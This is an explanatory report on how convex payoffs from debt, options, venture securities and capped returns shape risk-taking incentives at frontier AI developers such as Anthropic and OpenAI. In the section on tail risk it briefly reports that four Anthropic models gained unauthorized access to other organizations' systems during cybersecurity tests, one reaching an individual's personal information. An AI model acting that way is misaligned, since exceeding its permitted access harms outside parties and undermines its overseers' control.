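# How convex payoffs from venture finance and winner-take-all markets reward risk-taking by AI developers

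## The claim to be tested and the finance needed to test it

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. Its shareholders collect the profits if the models succeed, but if a model does great harm, much of the loss may fall on people who own no part of the company. One explanation from finance is that developers take such risks because their investors and employees profit from risk-taking. Some of the claims these people hold on the company have what economists call a convex payoff, which means that the holders gain more from good outcomes than they lose from bad ones, so uncertainty itself is worth money to them.

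Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described both the potential gains and the dangers of AI in the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, in November 2026. The prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), offers Class A common stock with one vote per share. The company wrote in its introduction that well-managed AI could greatly increase economic growth and bring cures for major diseases within reach. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes that passage alongside one from the risk factors on the concern that sufficiently advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Investors bought $81.3 billion of the shares, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains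 since* (2026).

A warning in a prospectus is weak evidence on its own. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks before they list. Anthropic also told investors that it "cannot assure you" it will achieve its purpose of benefiting humanity. A sceptical columnist highlighted that line in the L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), but granted that the filing was a fair example of its genre. The sentence about existential risk is harder to attribute to lawyers' caution, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). But the sentence applies only to systems that people build or run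 without appropriate safeguards, and it leaves open how likely that is.

A researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 warned that the leading AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) took up the phrase and asked how lawyers would word such a risk for investors. Anthropic answered, in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. An opinion piece, Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026), came closer to a financial argument, remarking that investors can buy the upside but nobody can buy out of the downside. That is a complaint about who bears the losses. This report tests the further claim that convex payoffs make the people who receive them want more risk than they otherwise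 would. Board members and regulators need some knowledge of finance to judge that claim.

### Payoffs, averages and spread

A payoff is what the holder of a claim receives at each possible value of the company. Suppose a company must choose between a safe plan that will make it worth 100 for certain and a risky plan that will make it worth 50 or 150 with equal odds. The mean, or average weighted by probability, is 100 under both plans. The variance, which measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean, is 0 for the safe plan and 2,500 for the risky one.

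Now let three people hold different claims on this company (in three separate cases, since the claims overlap).

| Claim | Company worth 50 | Company worth 100 | Company worth 150 | Average under the risky plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything above 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| Half of the company | 25 | 50 | 75 | 50 |
| The first 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 75 |

The holder of everything above 100 has a convex claim, which pays nothing under the safe plan and 25 on average under the risky one. The owner of half the company has a linear claim, worth 50 on average under either plan, so he has no reason to prefer one if he cares only about the average payoff. The holder of the first 100 has a concave claim, which pays 100 under the safe plan and 75 on average under the risky one.

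The general rule behind the table is Jensen's inequality, after the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen. For a convex payoff, the average of the payoff is at least as large as the payoff at the average outcome. With X for the uncertain value of the company, f for the payoff and E for the average:

E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X])

For the claim on everything above 100, the left side is 25 and the right side is 0. A concave payoff reverses the inequality, and a linear payoff makes the two sides equal.

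The risky plan creates no wealth in this example. Under it, the convex claim, on everything above 100, averages 25, and the concave claim, on the first 100, averages 75. The two claims make up the whole company, whose average value is still 100, so the added spread only transfers value from the concave claim to the convex one.

The gain also depends on how much the company is worth. The convex claim pays nothing until the company's value passes 100 and rises after that, so spread raises the average payoff only when the outcomes fall on both sides of 100. Suppose the same company were worth either 300 for certain, or 250 or 350 with equal odds. The claim would then pay either 200 for certain, or 150 or 250 with equal odds, which also averages 200. Its holder would no longer gain on average from the gamble, even though the terms of the claim were the same.

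### Where these shapes come from

Debt is a promise to pay a fixed sum, and lenders collect before shareholders do. Shares are a claim on what remains. If a company owes 100, its lenders have a claim on the first 100 and its shareholders have a claim on everything above that.

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose no more than they invested, which makes their payoff convex. Without it, shareholders of a company worth 50 that owed 100 would have to pay the missing 50 themselves. They would then lose 50 or gain 50 under the risky plan, for an average of zero, the same as under the safe plan. With limited liability, they keep the gain and the lenders bear the shortfall.

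A call option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price, called the strike. The holder uses it if the market price ends above the strike and otherwise lets it lapse. Anthropic's share sale gave a call option to the banks that ran it. They had 30 days to buy up to 147 million more shares, as CIOL's *Anthropic Prices IPO at $83 Ahead of Nasdaq Debut* (2026) reported, and the strike was the offer price of $83 less their fee. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, and the banks used the option in full, according to Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde* (2026). If the price had fallen to $70, they could have let the option lapse. (Banks normally use such options to deliver shares they have already sold to clients, so the gap between $83 and $97.17 was not simply their profit.) A share in an indebted company works like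 a call option on the company, with the debt as the strike.

Venture funds pool money from investors such as pension funds and university endowments and buy stakes in young companies. Most stakes return little and a few return many times their cost, a pattern known as the power law of venture returns. Fund managers usually keep a share of the profits, often about a fifth, but do not cover a matching share of the losses, which gives them something like a call option on the whole fund.

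The fact that venture investors hope for enormous winners does not show that they gain from risk as such, because outcomes can be lopsided even when an investor's payoff is linear. Suppose a young company without debt has a one in ten chance of being worth 1,000 and will otherwise be worth nothing. Its mean value is 100. An investor with an ordinary half share gets 50 on average, the same as from a company certain to be worth 100. His possible gain is far larger than his possible loss, but his claim is still linear. He has a reason to back long shots with a high average value, but no reason to prefer a long shot to a sure thing with the same average.

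### Commercial variance, ruin and tail risk

People who call an AI developer "risky" may mean any of three things, and the prospectus contains all of them.

Commercial variance is the spread in what the business will earn. Anthropic must order computing capacity long before it knows how much its customers will use. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged that it had underestimated its needs in the past and that an overestimate could leave it paying for idle equipment. A wrong guess in either direction costs the owners money, and an outsider might never notice.

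The risk of ruin is the chance that the company cannot pay what it owes. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic had committed itself to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, and held $131.8 billion of cash and short-term investments. Roughly half of that amount would cover the $69.8 billion of commitments due within twelve months. The danger comes in later years, when revenue has to cover the rest. Mills adds that a failure to meet certain obligations could trigger defaults on others. Bankruptcy would hurt shareholders, lenders and suppliers, and it could happen to a developer whose models had never harmed anyone.

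Tail risk is a small chance of a very large loss, and the losses that matter here are those to people outside the company. If Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% is right, the chance is not small. The most extreme example is extinction, and another is the misuse of a model to build biological weapons. Anthropic has also disclosed far smaller harms to outsiders. Four of its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and Mills reports that in one of these incidents a model accessed an individual's personal information. Investors knew of these incidents when they valued the company at more than $1 trillion.

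These risks can move in opposite directions. A developer that builds too many data centres raises its commercial variance and its risk of ruin, but the buildings themselves endanger few people. A developer that shortens its safety tests to keep pace with a rival may keep its customers and steady its revenue while raising the tail risk to everyone else. The finance above covers only the company's value. Harm to outsiders affects a shareholder's payoff to the extent that courts, regulators or customers make the company pay for it, and Anthropic itself doubts that insurers could cover the largest harms. Jensen's inequality can therefore show that a shareholder gains from a wider spread in company value, but not that he gains from a wider spread in what happens to the public. Anyone who argues that convex payoffs lead to reckless AI development has to establish that connection separately.

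### The four links of the claim

The claim has four links and fails if any one of them fails. If each link had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the claim would have about a 41% chance of holding. The steps that follow test the links in order.

1. Someone holds a claim on the developer that is convex where the company now stands. Debt, options and venture securities can all produce the bend, but the company's value has to be near enough to it for a gamble to reach across. A developer worth many times what it owes may have shareholders whose payoff is, for practical purposes, a straight line.

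2. The people who decide act on that payoff. At Anthropic the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote on most matters through a special share that carries no right to any money, and a trust whose members have no financial interest elects most of the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes the arrangement as insulation from investor pressure. The insulation may be incomplete, since the founders own ordinary shares too. Even a founder with a convex payoff may be risk-averse, meaning that he prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average.

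3. The gamble that pays these people is also the one that endangers others. David Hsu, who teaches at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to "fund a race to more autonomous AI" while it acknowledged that capability could outpace safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the core business plan to be recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, and reads the company as saying that it will lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, the profitable bet and the dangerous one are close to being the same bet. Anthropic's stated view is that "the market will reward" reliable and secure systems, a line quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*. On that view safety pays, and a shareholder who wanted a large gain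 would want careful development.

4. What developers do fits this account better than it fits the rival accounts. A company might race because its leaders think a less careful competitor will otherwise get there first, or because they expect the benefits to outweigh the danger, or because they misjudge the danger. All of these could produce the same haste in a company whose claims were perfectly linear. Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, and that figure is compatible with every one of these accounts. So, nearly, is Amodei's promise on the day of the listing, reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, to take "as long as is necessary" over training and release. Mowshowitz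 reads the prospectus as saying that the company will not slow the frontier on its own, which is what one would expect of a gambler and also of someone who fears being overtaken. Only conduct on which the accounts disagree can tell them apart, such as a developer that takes more risk as its debts grow while its rivals and its beliefs stay the same.

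## Learn when shareholders gain from a gamble

A company that owes money can sometimes make its shareholders richer by choosing a worse plan, provided the plan is risky enough. Economists call this risk-shifting, or asset substitution, because shareholders swap safe assets for risky ones and leave much of the added risk with the lenders. The temptation depends mostly on how much the company owes relative to what it is worth.

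### A careful plan and a fast one

Suppose a company can follow one of two plans, Careful or Fast. Careful makes it worth 100 for certain. Fast makes it worth 150 or 30 with equal odds, for an average of 90, which is 10 less than Careful. Lenders again collect before shareholders. For simplicity, interest is zero and everyone cares only about averages.

| Debt | Plan | Shareholders' average | Lenders' average | Whole company |
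| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | Careful | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| 80 | Fast | 35 (70 or 0) | 55 (80 or 30) | 90 |
| 20 | Careful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 20 | Fast | 70 (130 or 10) | 20 | 90 |

With a debt of 80, the shareholders gain 15 by choosing Fast, but the lenders lose 25, so Fast is the worse plan for the company as a whole. With a debt of 20, the company can repay its lenders even if Fast fails. The shareholders would then bear the full loss from choosing the worse plan, so they choose Careful.

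Shareholders do better with Fast once the debt passes 50. For any debt D between 30 and 100, Careful pays them 100 − D, while Fast pays them half of (150 − D) on average. Their gain from choosing Fast peaks at 25 when the debt is 100, because Careful would then leave them nothing. At higher debts the gain shrinks, reaching zero at 150, where even success would only repay the lenders. The temptation to gamble is therefore strongest when the debt is close to what the company would be worth under the safe plan.

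### The share as an option

The theory behind this example comes from a paper on pricing options. Black and Scholes (1973), in *The Pricing of Options and Corporate Liabilities*, imagine a company that must pay its bondholders a fixed sum in ten years and can pay its shareholders nothing before then. At the end it sells its assets, repays the bonds if possible and gives the shareholders whatever remains. Black and Scholes observe that the bondholders in effect own the assets and have given the shareholders an option to buy them back. The strike is the face value of the debt, so their formula for the price of a call also gives the value of the shares:

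S = V × N(d₁) − D × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(V/D) + (r + σ²/2) × T] / (σ√T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

(Black and Scholes use other letters.) The symbols mean the following:

- S is the value of all the shares today.
- V is the value of the whole company today, shares and debt together.
- D is the fixed sum that the company owes.
- T is the number of years until the debt falls due.
- r is the yearly interest rate on a riskless loan.
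- σ is the volatility, meaning the standard deviation of the company's yearly return. Its square is the variance.
- N(d) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below d.
- e is the constant 2.718..., and ln is the natural logarithm.

Black and Scholes derive the formula by constructing a riskless position from a stock and its options. Suppose a stock costs $15, an option on it costs $5, and the option's price moves by half as much as the stock's. An investor who buys one share and sells two options is protected against small movements in the stock's price, because gains on one side offset losses on the other. If he keeps adjusting the proportions as prices change, he bears no risk. The position must then earn the riskless interest rate, since otherwise speculators could borrow money and profit from the difference. Only one option price satisfies that condition at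 every moment. The formula doesn't include the stock's expected growth, so two investors who disagree about a company's prospects can still agree on what the option is worth, given the stock's price and volatility.

Volatility stays in the formula, and it raises the value of the shares. This is another case of Jensen's inequality. With V fixed, a higher σ adds to what shareholders collect when the company ends up worth more than D, without adding to their losses when it ends up worth less, because they already get nothing at D. Black and Scholes credit the economist Robert Merton with proving that an option's value always rises with the variance. The option's value can never exceed that of the underlying asset, which here is the whole company.

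How much it rises depends on the debt. The next table applies the formula to a company worth 100 when volatility rises from 20% to 60%. The debt is due in one year and the interest rate is zero.

| Debt | Shares at 20% volatility | Shares at 60% volatility | Shareholders' gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 8.0 | 23.6 | 15.6 |
| 80 | 21.2 | 32.6 | 11.4 |
| 50 | 50.0 | 52.5 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 80.0 | 80.0 | less than 0.1 |

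If a company is worth five times its debt and the debt is due in a year, tripling the company's volatility adds almost nothing to the value of its shares. If the debt of 20 is due in ten years instead, the same change in volatility raises the value of the shares by about 7. The company's value can move further over a longer period, and in the formula more time has much the same effect as more variance. Whether a company is "far above the strike" therefore depends on how far its value could move before the debt is due, as well as on the ratio of its value to its debt.

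The formula assumes a single debt, constant volatility and no payments to shareholders along the way, which is true of few real companies. It also takes V as given, but choosing Fast in the example above lowers V by 10. The formula is a fair guide to the direction of the incentive and how quickly it fades, but it is unreliable for calculating the exact sum.

### Switching after the loan

Black and Scholes explained what shares in an indebted company are worth. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) asked how an owner who held such shares would run the company. They argued that nobody lends $100 million to a business in which the owner has invested $10,000 because the owner would choose projects with enormous payoffs and a very low chance of success. He would keep most of the gains, and the creditors would bear most of the losses. They compared him to a poker player who borrows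 at a fixed rate and can lose only a small stake of his own.

In Jensen and Meckling's argument, the owner gains by switching projects after he borrows. He promises a low-variance project, sells bonds at a price that suits it, and then takes the high-variance project. If he had to commit to a project before borrowing, the lenders would set their terms accordingly and he would have nothing to gain from the worse one. Jensen and Meckling also show that the owner can profit from the riskier project even when it lowers the company's total value. His gain equals the lenders' loss minus the company's loss, which for the move from Careful to Fast is 25 − 10 = 15.

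*The option pricing model and the risk factor of stock*, published by Galai and Masulis in 1976, also showed how unanticipated changes in a company's assets or financing can affect its debt and its shares differently. Mergers were among the cases it covered. Suppose two companies each owe 100, and each turns out to be worth 50 or 150 with equal odds, independently of the other. The shares of each are worth 25 on average, or 50 for the pair. If the companies merge, the new company owes 200 and leaves something for shareholders only when both businesses succeed, which happens a quarter of the time. Its shares are worth 25 on average. The businesses themselves haven't changed, but if only one succeeds, its surplus now helps pay the other's debt, so the lenders are 25 better off on average. An indebted company that splits off its steady business can instead move value from lenders to shareholders.

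Shareholders can also take value from lenders without a gamble. Black and Scholes describe an extreme case in which a company sells everything it owns and pays the proceeds to its shareholders as a dividend, leaving the bonds worthless. A large dividend may well be easier to arrange than a risky project.

### What lenders can do about it

Most lenders know this. Jensen and Meckling write that the owner can take wealth only from naive bondholders, because others will pay less for the bonds. Suppose the company needs to borrow 80 and its lenders expect it to choose Fast. They will ask for a repayment of 130, since they will receive 130 or 30 with equal odds, an average of 80. The shareholders will then receive 20 or nothing, an average of 10. If they could have committed to Careful, they would have owed 80 and kept 20. The shareholders therefore bear the loss from choosing Fast, and they should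 be willing to give up almost 10 to make a promise to choose Careful believable.

The owner can accept covenants, which are conditions in a loan contract that commonly limit dividends and further borrowing or require the company to keep a minimum of working capital. The owner can also pay for an independent audit. But Jensen and Meckling doubt that any contract could remove the problem entirely, because the lenders would need terms covering most of the company's operations and would almost have to run the business.

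Joseph Stiglitz and Andrew Weiss (1981), in *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information*, argued that a lender may earn less by charging more interest, because higher rates push borrowers towards riskier projects and drive away safer borrowers. In the example above, a lender who asks for a repayment of 49 gets it, because the shareholders prefer Careful. If he asks for 60, they switch to Fast and he receives 45 on average. He would have to ask for more than 68 to do better than 49 again. Stiglitz and Weiss concluded that lenders may refuse to lend more at any interest rate. If so, companies with obvious opportunities to gamble may never be able to borrow much, which would make risk-shifting hard to find in the data even if the incentive is real.

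Lenders can also claim part of the upside. Richard Green's *Investment Incentives, Debt, and Warrants* (1984) showed that a right to convert debt into shares can remove the incentive to gamble. Suppose the lenders may exchange their claim of 80 for three quarters of the company. Under Careful, they keep the debt, since three quarters of 100 is only 75, and the shareholders receive 20 as before. If Fast succeeds, the lenders convert and take 112.5, leaving the shareholders 37.5. If it fails, the shareholders get nothing. Fast now pays the shareholders 18.75 on average, slightly less than Careful, so they choose Careful and the lenders never need to convert.

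A conversion right stops the gamble only if its terms are generous enough. A right to 60% of the company would leave the shareholders an average of 30 under Fast, so they would still gamble. Convertible preferred stock, the usual venture security, combines a fixed claim with such a conversion right, so treating its liquidation preference as an ordinary loan overstates the incentive to take risks.

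Shareholders may also avoid a gamble because they would lose later profits if it failed. Suppose a company that repays its debt of 80 will earn its shareholders a further sum F, while one that defaults will earn them nothing more. Careful is worth 20 + F to them and Fast is worth 35 + F/2, so they prefer Careful if F is above 30. Some of these losses can begin well before a default. Jensen and Meckling give the example of computer makers, whose customers rely on them for maintenance and new software and may buy elsewhere if they doubt the company will survive. Managers also have reason to avoid bankruptcy, since they may lose well-paid jobs.

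*Agency Costs, Risk Management, and Capital Structure* (Leland, 1998) models a company whose shareholders can raise its risk after it borrows. Once lenders and owners adapt to that possibility, the company borrows less and pays higher interest, but it loses little value across the range of cases Leland considered. This estimate depends on the choices the model allows shareholders, and it counts only losses to the company's investors, not harm to the public.

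### What indebted companies have done

The theory makes a prediction that researchers can test, which is that companies take more risk as they approach default. The results conflict.

*Empirical Evidence of Risk Shifting in Financially Distressed Firms* (Eisdorfer, 2008) tests for risk shifting in 40 years of data on corporate investment. Companies normally invest less when the future is more uncertain, because an investment is hard to undo and waiting lets them learn more. Shareholders of a company near default have a reason to want the opposite, since uncertainty gives their shares value. Eisdorfer found that higher volatility increased investment among distressed companies, and that their investments generated less value when uncertainty was high. The lower value strengthens the evidence for risk shifting, because if uncertain times had brought these companies better opportunities, their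 investments should have generated more value.

Still, the amount a company invests only indirectly measures the risk it takes, and companies in distress differ from healthy ones in many ways besides their debt. Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, addressed both problems by studying oil and gas companies. They report spending on exploratory wells, which search for new deposits, separately from spending on development wells, which are drilled in places already known to hold oil or gas. In the sample of 184 companies, 26.4% of 12,574 exploratory wells failed, compared with 4.3% of 88,277 development wells. The share of investment that goes to exploration therefore directly measures how much risk a company chooses.

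Gilje found that the share of high-risk investment fell as companies went deeper into debt. When leverage (debt relative to the company's size) rose by one standard deviation, the share fell by 8.5% of its average level. In the most indebted quarter of the sample, it fell by 21.6%. Companies also cut back on risk in the years before they went bankrupt.

These correlations could be misleading if cautious companies also happened to borrow more, so Gilje turned to 1998 and 2008, when commodity shocks pushed up leverage in the industry. The companies affected by the shocks reduced their risk by more than a control group did over the same period. The reduction was most common among companies with bank loans, debt due soon and strict financial covenants. None of the banks had explicitly restricted exploration, but Gilje suggests that the financial covenants gave them indirect influence over it.

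That is strong evidence against the simple prediction, but oil drilling may be an unusually weak test of it. A company that drills many wells spreads its risk across them, so making a somewhat larger share of them exploratory may not change its total value enough to help shareholders when its debt is heavy. Some risk remains, since in 27% of company-years new discoveries added no more in reserves than the company had spent on exploration. Exploration probably also takes longer to pay off than development, so a company short of cash might cut exploration simply to meet its next payment.

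New Century, an American mortgage lender that went bankrupt in early 2007, looks much more like the gambler the theory describes. *Going for broke* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2010) examines the company's individual loans. In 2004 New Century suddenly began to issue large numbers of interest-only loans, which let borrowers put off repaying the principal. The borrowers had high incomes and good credit scores, but the loans were riskier than standard ones and their returns depended more on house prices. Landier and colleagues link the change to the US central bank's sharp tightening of monetary policy that spring.

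The new loans' dependence on house prices is important because New Century already held assets that would lose value if prices fell. The company might then fail even without the new loans, so its shareholders had little to lose if those loans went bad too. If prices rose, the company would survive and the new loans would add to its profits. A company in that position gains most from bets that fail at the same time as its existing assets, whereas an ordinary investor would diversify.

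William Black, who helped investigate failed American savings and loan associations in the 1980s, rejects this account. In *The Worst of the Worst of the Worst* (2015), he calls New Century a case of accounting control fraud, in which the people who run a company use false accounts to enrich themselves. He says that the investigations had already refuted the gambling explanation in 1984. Shareholders gain from a gamble only if it has some chance of success, while managers who collect bonuses on false profits gain even if failure is certain. The pattern of New Century's loans fits a gamble, but one company's loan book cannot rule out fraud, and both may have occurred. In a later version of their study, *The Risk-Shifting Hypothesis* (2011), Landier, Sraer and Thesmar claim only that their evidence is consistent with risk-shifting.

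*In the Path of the Storm* (Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa, 2019) helps to reconcile these results by examining American industrial companies after hurricanes struck them. Moderately distressed companies moved investment into high-risk, low-value lines of business, as the theory predicts, and later failed at abnormally high rates, according to the preprint. Highly distressed companies in theory had an even stronger incentive to do the same, but they did not, because they had broken their loan covenants, which gave creditors enough control to stop them.

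Creditors' responses explain much of the disagreement. The companies Gilje studied cut risk most where banks had strict covenants, and those in the hurricane study gambled where creditors had not yet taken control. The type of decision also matters. *Financial distress and corporate risk management* (Purnanandam, 2008) studies hedging, the use of financial contracts to offset price swings. Its model predicts that moderately indebted companies hedge more as their debt rises, and that highly indebted ones hedge less. So a company might protect itself against changes in fuel prices while betting on a new product, and a researcher who measured only one of these would misjudge how much risk the company was taking.

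The evidence suggests that the incentive is real but that other forces often outweigh it, as they did for the average company in Gilje's sample. Heavy debt is therefore a reason to examine a company's conduct, but by itself it is weak evidence that the company is gambling.

### Three questions to ask about a company

1. What fixed claims come before the shares? Bank loans and bonds are the obvious ones, but leases and long-term purchase commitments can work in a similar way. A commitment to buy something the company could resell counts only for the part it could not recover. Damages owed to people the company has harmed also rank ahead of shareholders. For each claim, note when it falls due and whether its holder can convert it into shares.

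2. How near is the company to those claims? One rough measure is ln(V/D) divided by σ√T, using the volatility that the company would have if it took the gamble. It gives the distance between the company's value and its debt in units of how far the value is likely to move before the debt is due. At 60% volatility, the company worth 100 with a debt of 20 scores 2.7 if the debt falls due in one year and only 0.8 if it falls due in ten. Around 3 or higher, the shareholders gain very little from extra risk. Near zero, they gain a great deal. The estimate of V deserves particular suspicion for a young company, because it may rest almost entirely on profits that nobody has earned yet.

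3. Who can change the company's risk without the lenders noticing in time? Look for decisions that insiders can take quickly and that outsiders cannot easily see, and check whether the lenders have covenants that would let them step in. Debt that the company must renew every year gives lenders a regular chance to leave. If they foresaw the gamble and charged for it when they made the loan, the shareholders have already paid for the risk. They may still choose the gamble, because the price of the loan no longer depends on what they do.

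Limited liability makes equity's payoff convex only if the company might owe more than it can pay. People often overlook this condition and call all equity convex. Conversion rights can even make the payoff concave. In Green's case above, the shareholders keep all of the company's value between 80 and about 107, but only a quarter of anything beyond that. They would get about 27 if the company were certain to be worth 107, but only about 19 on average if it were equally likely to be worth 87 or 127.

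## List who holds which claim on an AI developer

Besides lenders and shareholders, an AI developer usually has other claimants, who may include venture investors, chip suppliers, cloud companies, employees and a charity. A gamble that makes one of them richer can make another poorer. To see who gains, an analyst can list the claims in the order in which the company would pay them, choose a value for the company, and work down the list until the money runs out, recording what each holder receives. Repeating this for many values gives each holder a line on a graph. The analyst can then mark where each line bends and where the company's current value falls.

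### Convertible preferred stock

Venture investors usually hold convertible preferred stock. When someone buys the company or winds it up, they can either take a fixed sum, called the liquidation preference, or exchange their stock for common shares and take a percentage. Suppose they put in 40 for a quarter of the company, with a preference of 40. A quarter is worth more than 40 only if the company is worth more than 160, so below that they take the preference. Founders and employees, who hold the common shares, get nothing if the company is worth less than 40. Between 40 and 160 they get everything above 40, and beyond 160 they get three quarters of the total.

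| Safe plan | Gamble with equal odds | Common holders: safe, gamble | Investors: safe, gamble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 20 or 180 | 60, 67.5 | 40, 32.5 |
| 160 | 60 or 260 | 120, 107.5 | 40, 52.5 |
| 1,000 | 900 or 1,100 | 750, 750 | 250, 250 |

When the company is worth 100, the common holders are in much the same position as shareholders of an indebted company, and the gamble moves 7.5 from the investors to them. At 160 it moves 12.5 from the common holders to the investors, who still collect 40 if the gamble fails and convert for 65 if it succeeds. At 1,000 neither group gains. The payoffs therefore fit the familiar picture of venture investors pushing cautious founders to gamble only at some company values, and at others it is the founders who gain from gambling at the investors' expense.

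A newly funded company's headline valuation always equals the value at which the new investors would convert. Here they paid 40 for a quarter of the company, so the press would report a valuation of 160. But that figure treats common and preferred shares as equally valuable. Suppose the company will be worth either 20 or 240, with equal odds. The investors get 20 or 60, which averages 40, so they paid a fair price. The company's average value is only 130, and the common shares average 90, although the headline valuation implies 120.

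Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev corrected for this in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020), which covers 135 American private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. Reported valuations averaged 48% above the paper's estimates of fair value, and common shares were overvalued by 56%. Many investors had better protection than in the example. At 30% of the companies, the latest investors ranked ahead of everyone else, and at 15% they had a guaranteed return if the company listed. The estimates come from an option-pricing model, so they depend on the assumed volatility. The companies also raised their money before the AI boom.

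If the 160 in the example were 48% too high, the company would be worth about 108. That lies between the two bends, where a small gamble does not change any holder's average payoff. Only a gamble wide enough to risk a value below 40 could favour the common holders. Anyone who infers incentives from a headline valuation may therefore place the company at the wrong bend.

A developer's value has to fall much further for some investors than for others before their liquidation preference is worth more than their shares. Menlo Ventures, an early backer of Anthropic, had invested about $1 billion and held a stake worth about $14 billion, according to press reports collected in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. If Menlo's preference equalled its investment, Anthropic would have had to lose more than nine tenths of its value before Menlo preferred its money back. Investors in the May 2026 round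 bought in at a valuation of around $965 billion, Hindustan Times reported, so a much smaller fall would have made them prefer theirs.

Preferred stock normally converts to common stock when a company lists its shares, and both bends then disappear.

### Convertible notes and SAFEs

Anthropic also raised money through convertible notes, which are loans that the holder can exchange for shares, and through SAFEs (simple agreements for future equity). A SAFE investor pays now for shares he will receive at a later funding round, often with a cap on the valuation used to price them. Suppose he pays 10 with a cap of 100. If the company's valuation at the next round is 50, he gets shares worth 10. If it is 300, he gets a tenth of the company, worth 30. His payoff is flat below the cap and rises above it, much like a preferred investor's.

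Before it listed, Anthropic reported a net loss of $104.0 billion for the first nine months of 2026, of which $94.3 billion came from changes in the value of its convertible notes, according to Financial Express. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) explains that as Anthropic's price rose, the instruments it had sold to investors became worth more, and accountants record that increase as a loss to the company. An ordinary loan would not have gained nearly as much value when the borrower prospered. Most of these investors evidently held notes far above the conversion point, where a note behaves like a share, and Mowshowitz likewise treats the notes as effectively converted.

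The notes that Broadcom, a chip company, agreed to accept are closer to debt. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement for up to $42 billion in notes, which Anthropic can use only to cover the rent on equipment it leases from Broadcom. Each quarter, Anthropic adds the interest to what it owes instead of paying it in cash. The rate is normally 9% a year, but 13% during a "Breach Period". At 9%, a $100 note would grow to about $156 in five years.

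If Anthropic misses revenue conditions in the agreement, Broadcom may convert notes into shares at 85% of the market price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, a summary of reporting by Fortune. Each $100 of notes would then buy shares worth about $118, whatever the share price. In Richard Green's warrant example above, conversion gave lenders a set fraction of the company, so they shared in any success. Broadcom would instead get shares of a set value, so the other shareholders would give up more of the company the further the share price had fallen. However, paying in shares would make Anthropic less likely to run out of cash.

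Other money arrives only if Anthropic reaches targets. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reported that Amazon agreed to lend up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic meets milestones for computing capacity. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue. The payoff jumps at the target, so a company heading for revenue of 95 when the target is 100 has a reason to swap its plan for an even chance of 85 or 105, while one heading for 105 has a reason to play safe. Because the money is a loan, the effect is probably modest unless the company badly needs it.

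### OpenAI's cap on returns

When OpenAI set up a for-profit company in March 2019, it announced in *OpenAI LP* that its first investors' returns would be capped at 100 times their investment, and that it expected lower caps for later investors. Any returns above the caps would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company.

A cap on returns matters most to an investor who is counting on a very rare success. Suppose a project returns nothing with a probability of 50%, twice the investment with 49%, and 1,000 times the investment with 1%. The average return is 0.98 + 10 = 10.98 times the investment. A cap of 100 times reduces it to 0.98 + 1 = 1.98. If the alternative is a safer project that returns 2.5 times for certain, the cap would make the investor switch from the gamble to the safer project, even though it takes effect only 1% of the time.

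The missing 9 would have gone to the nonprofit, which held the claim on everything above the caps. That claim would pay nothing in an ordinary success and a vast amount in an extreme one. The cap therefore made investors' payoff concave at the top, while the nonprofit, which controlled the company, held the most convex claim on it. A charity may or may not respond to such a payoff as an investor does, but the design did not remove convexity from OpenAI.

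OpenAI dropped the caps in its recapitalisation of October 2025, and investors and employees now hold ordinary stock. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written to employees in May that a capped structure made sense when one dominant effort to build artificial general intelligence seemed possible, but not in a world with many such companies. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, which OpenAI valued at roughly $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025). It also received a warrant, which works like a call option and gives it significant additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

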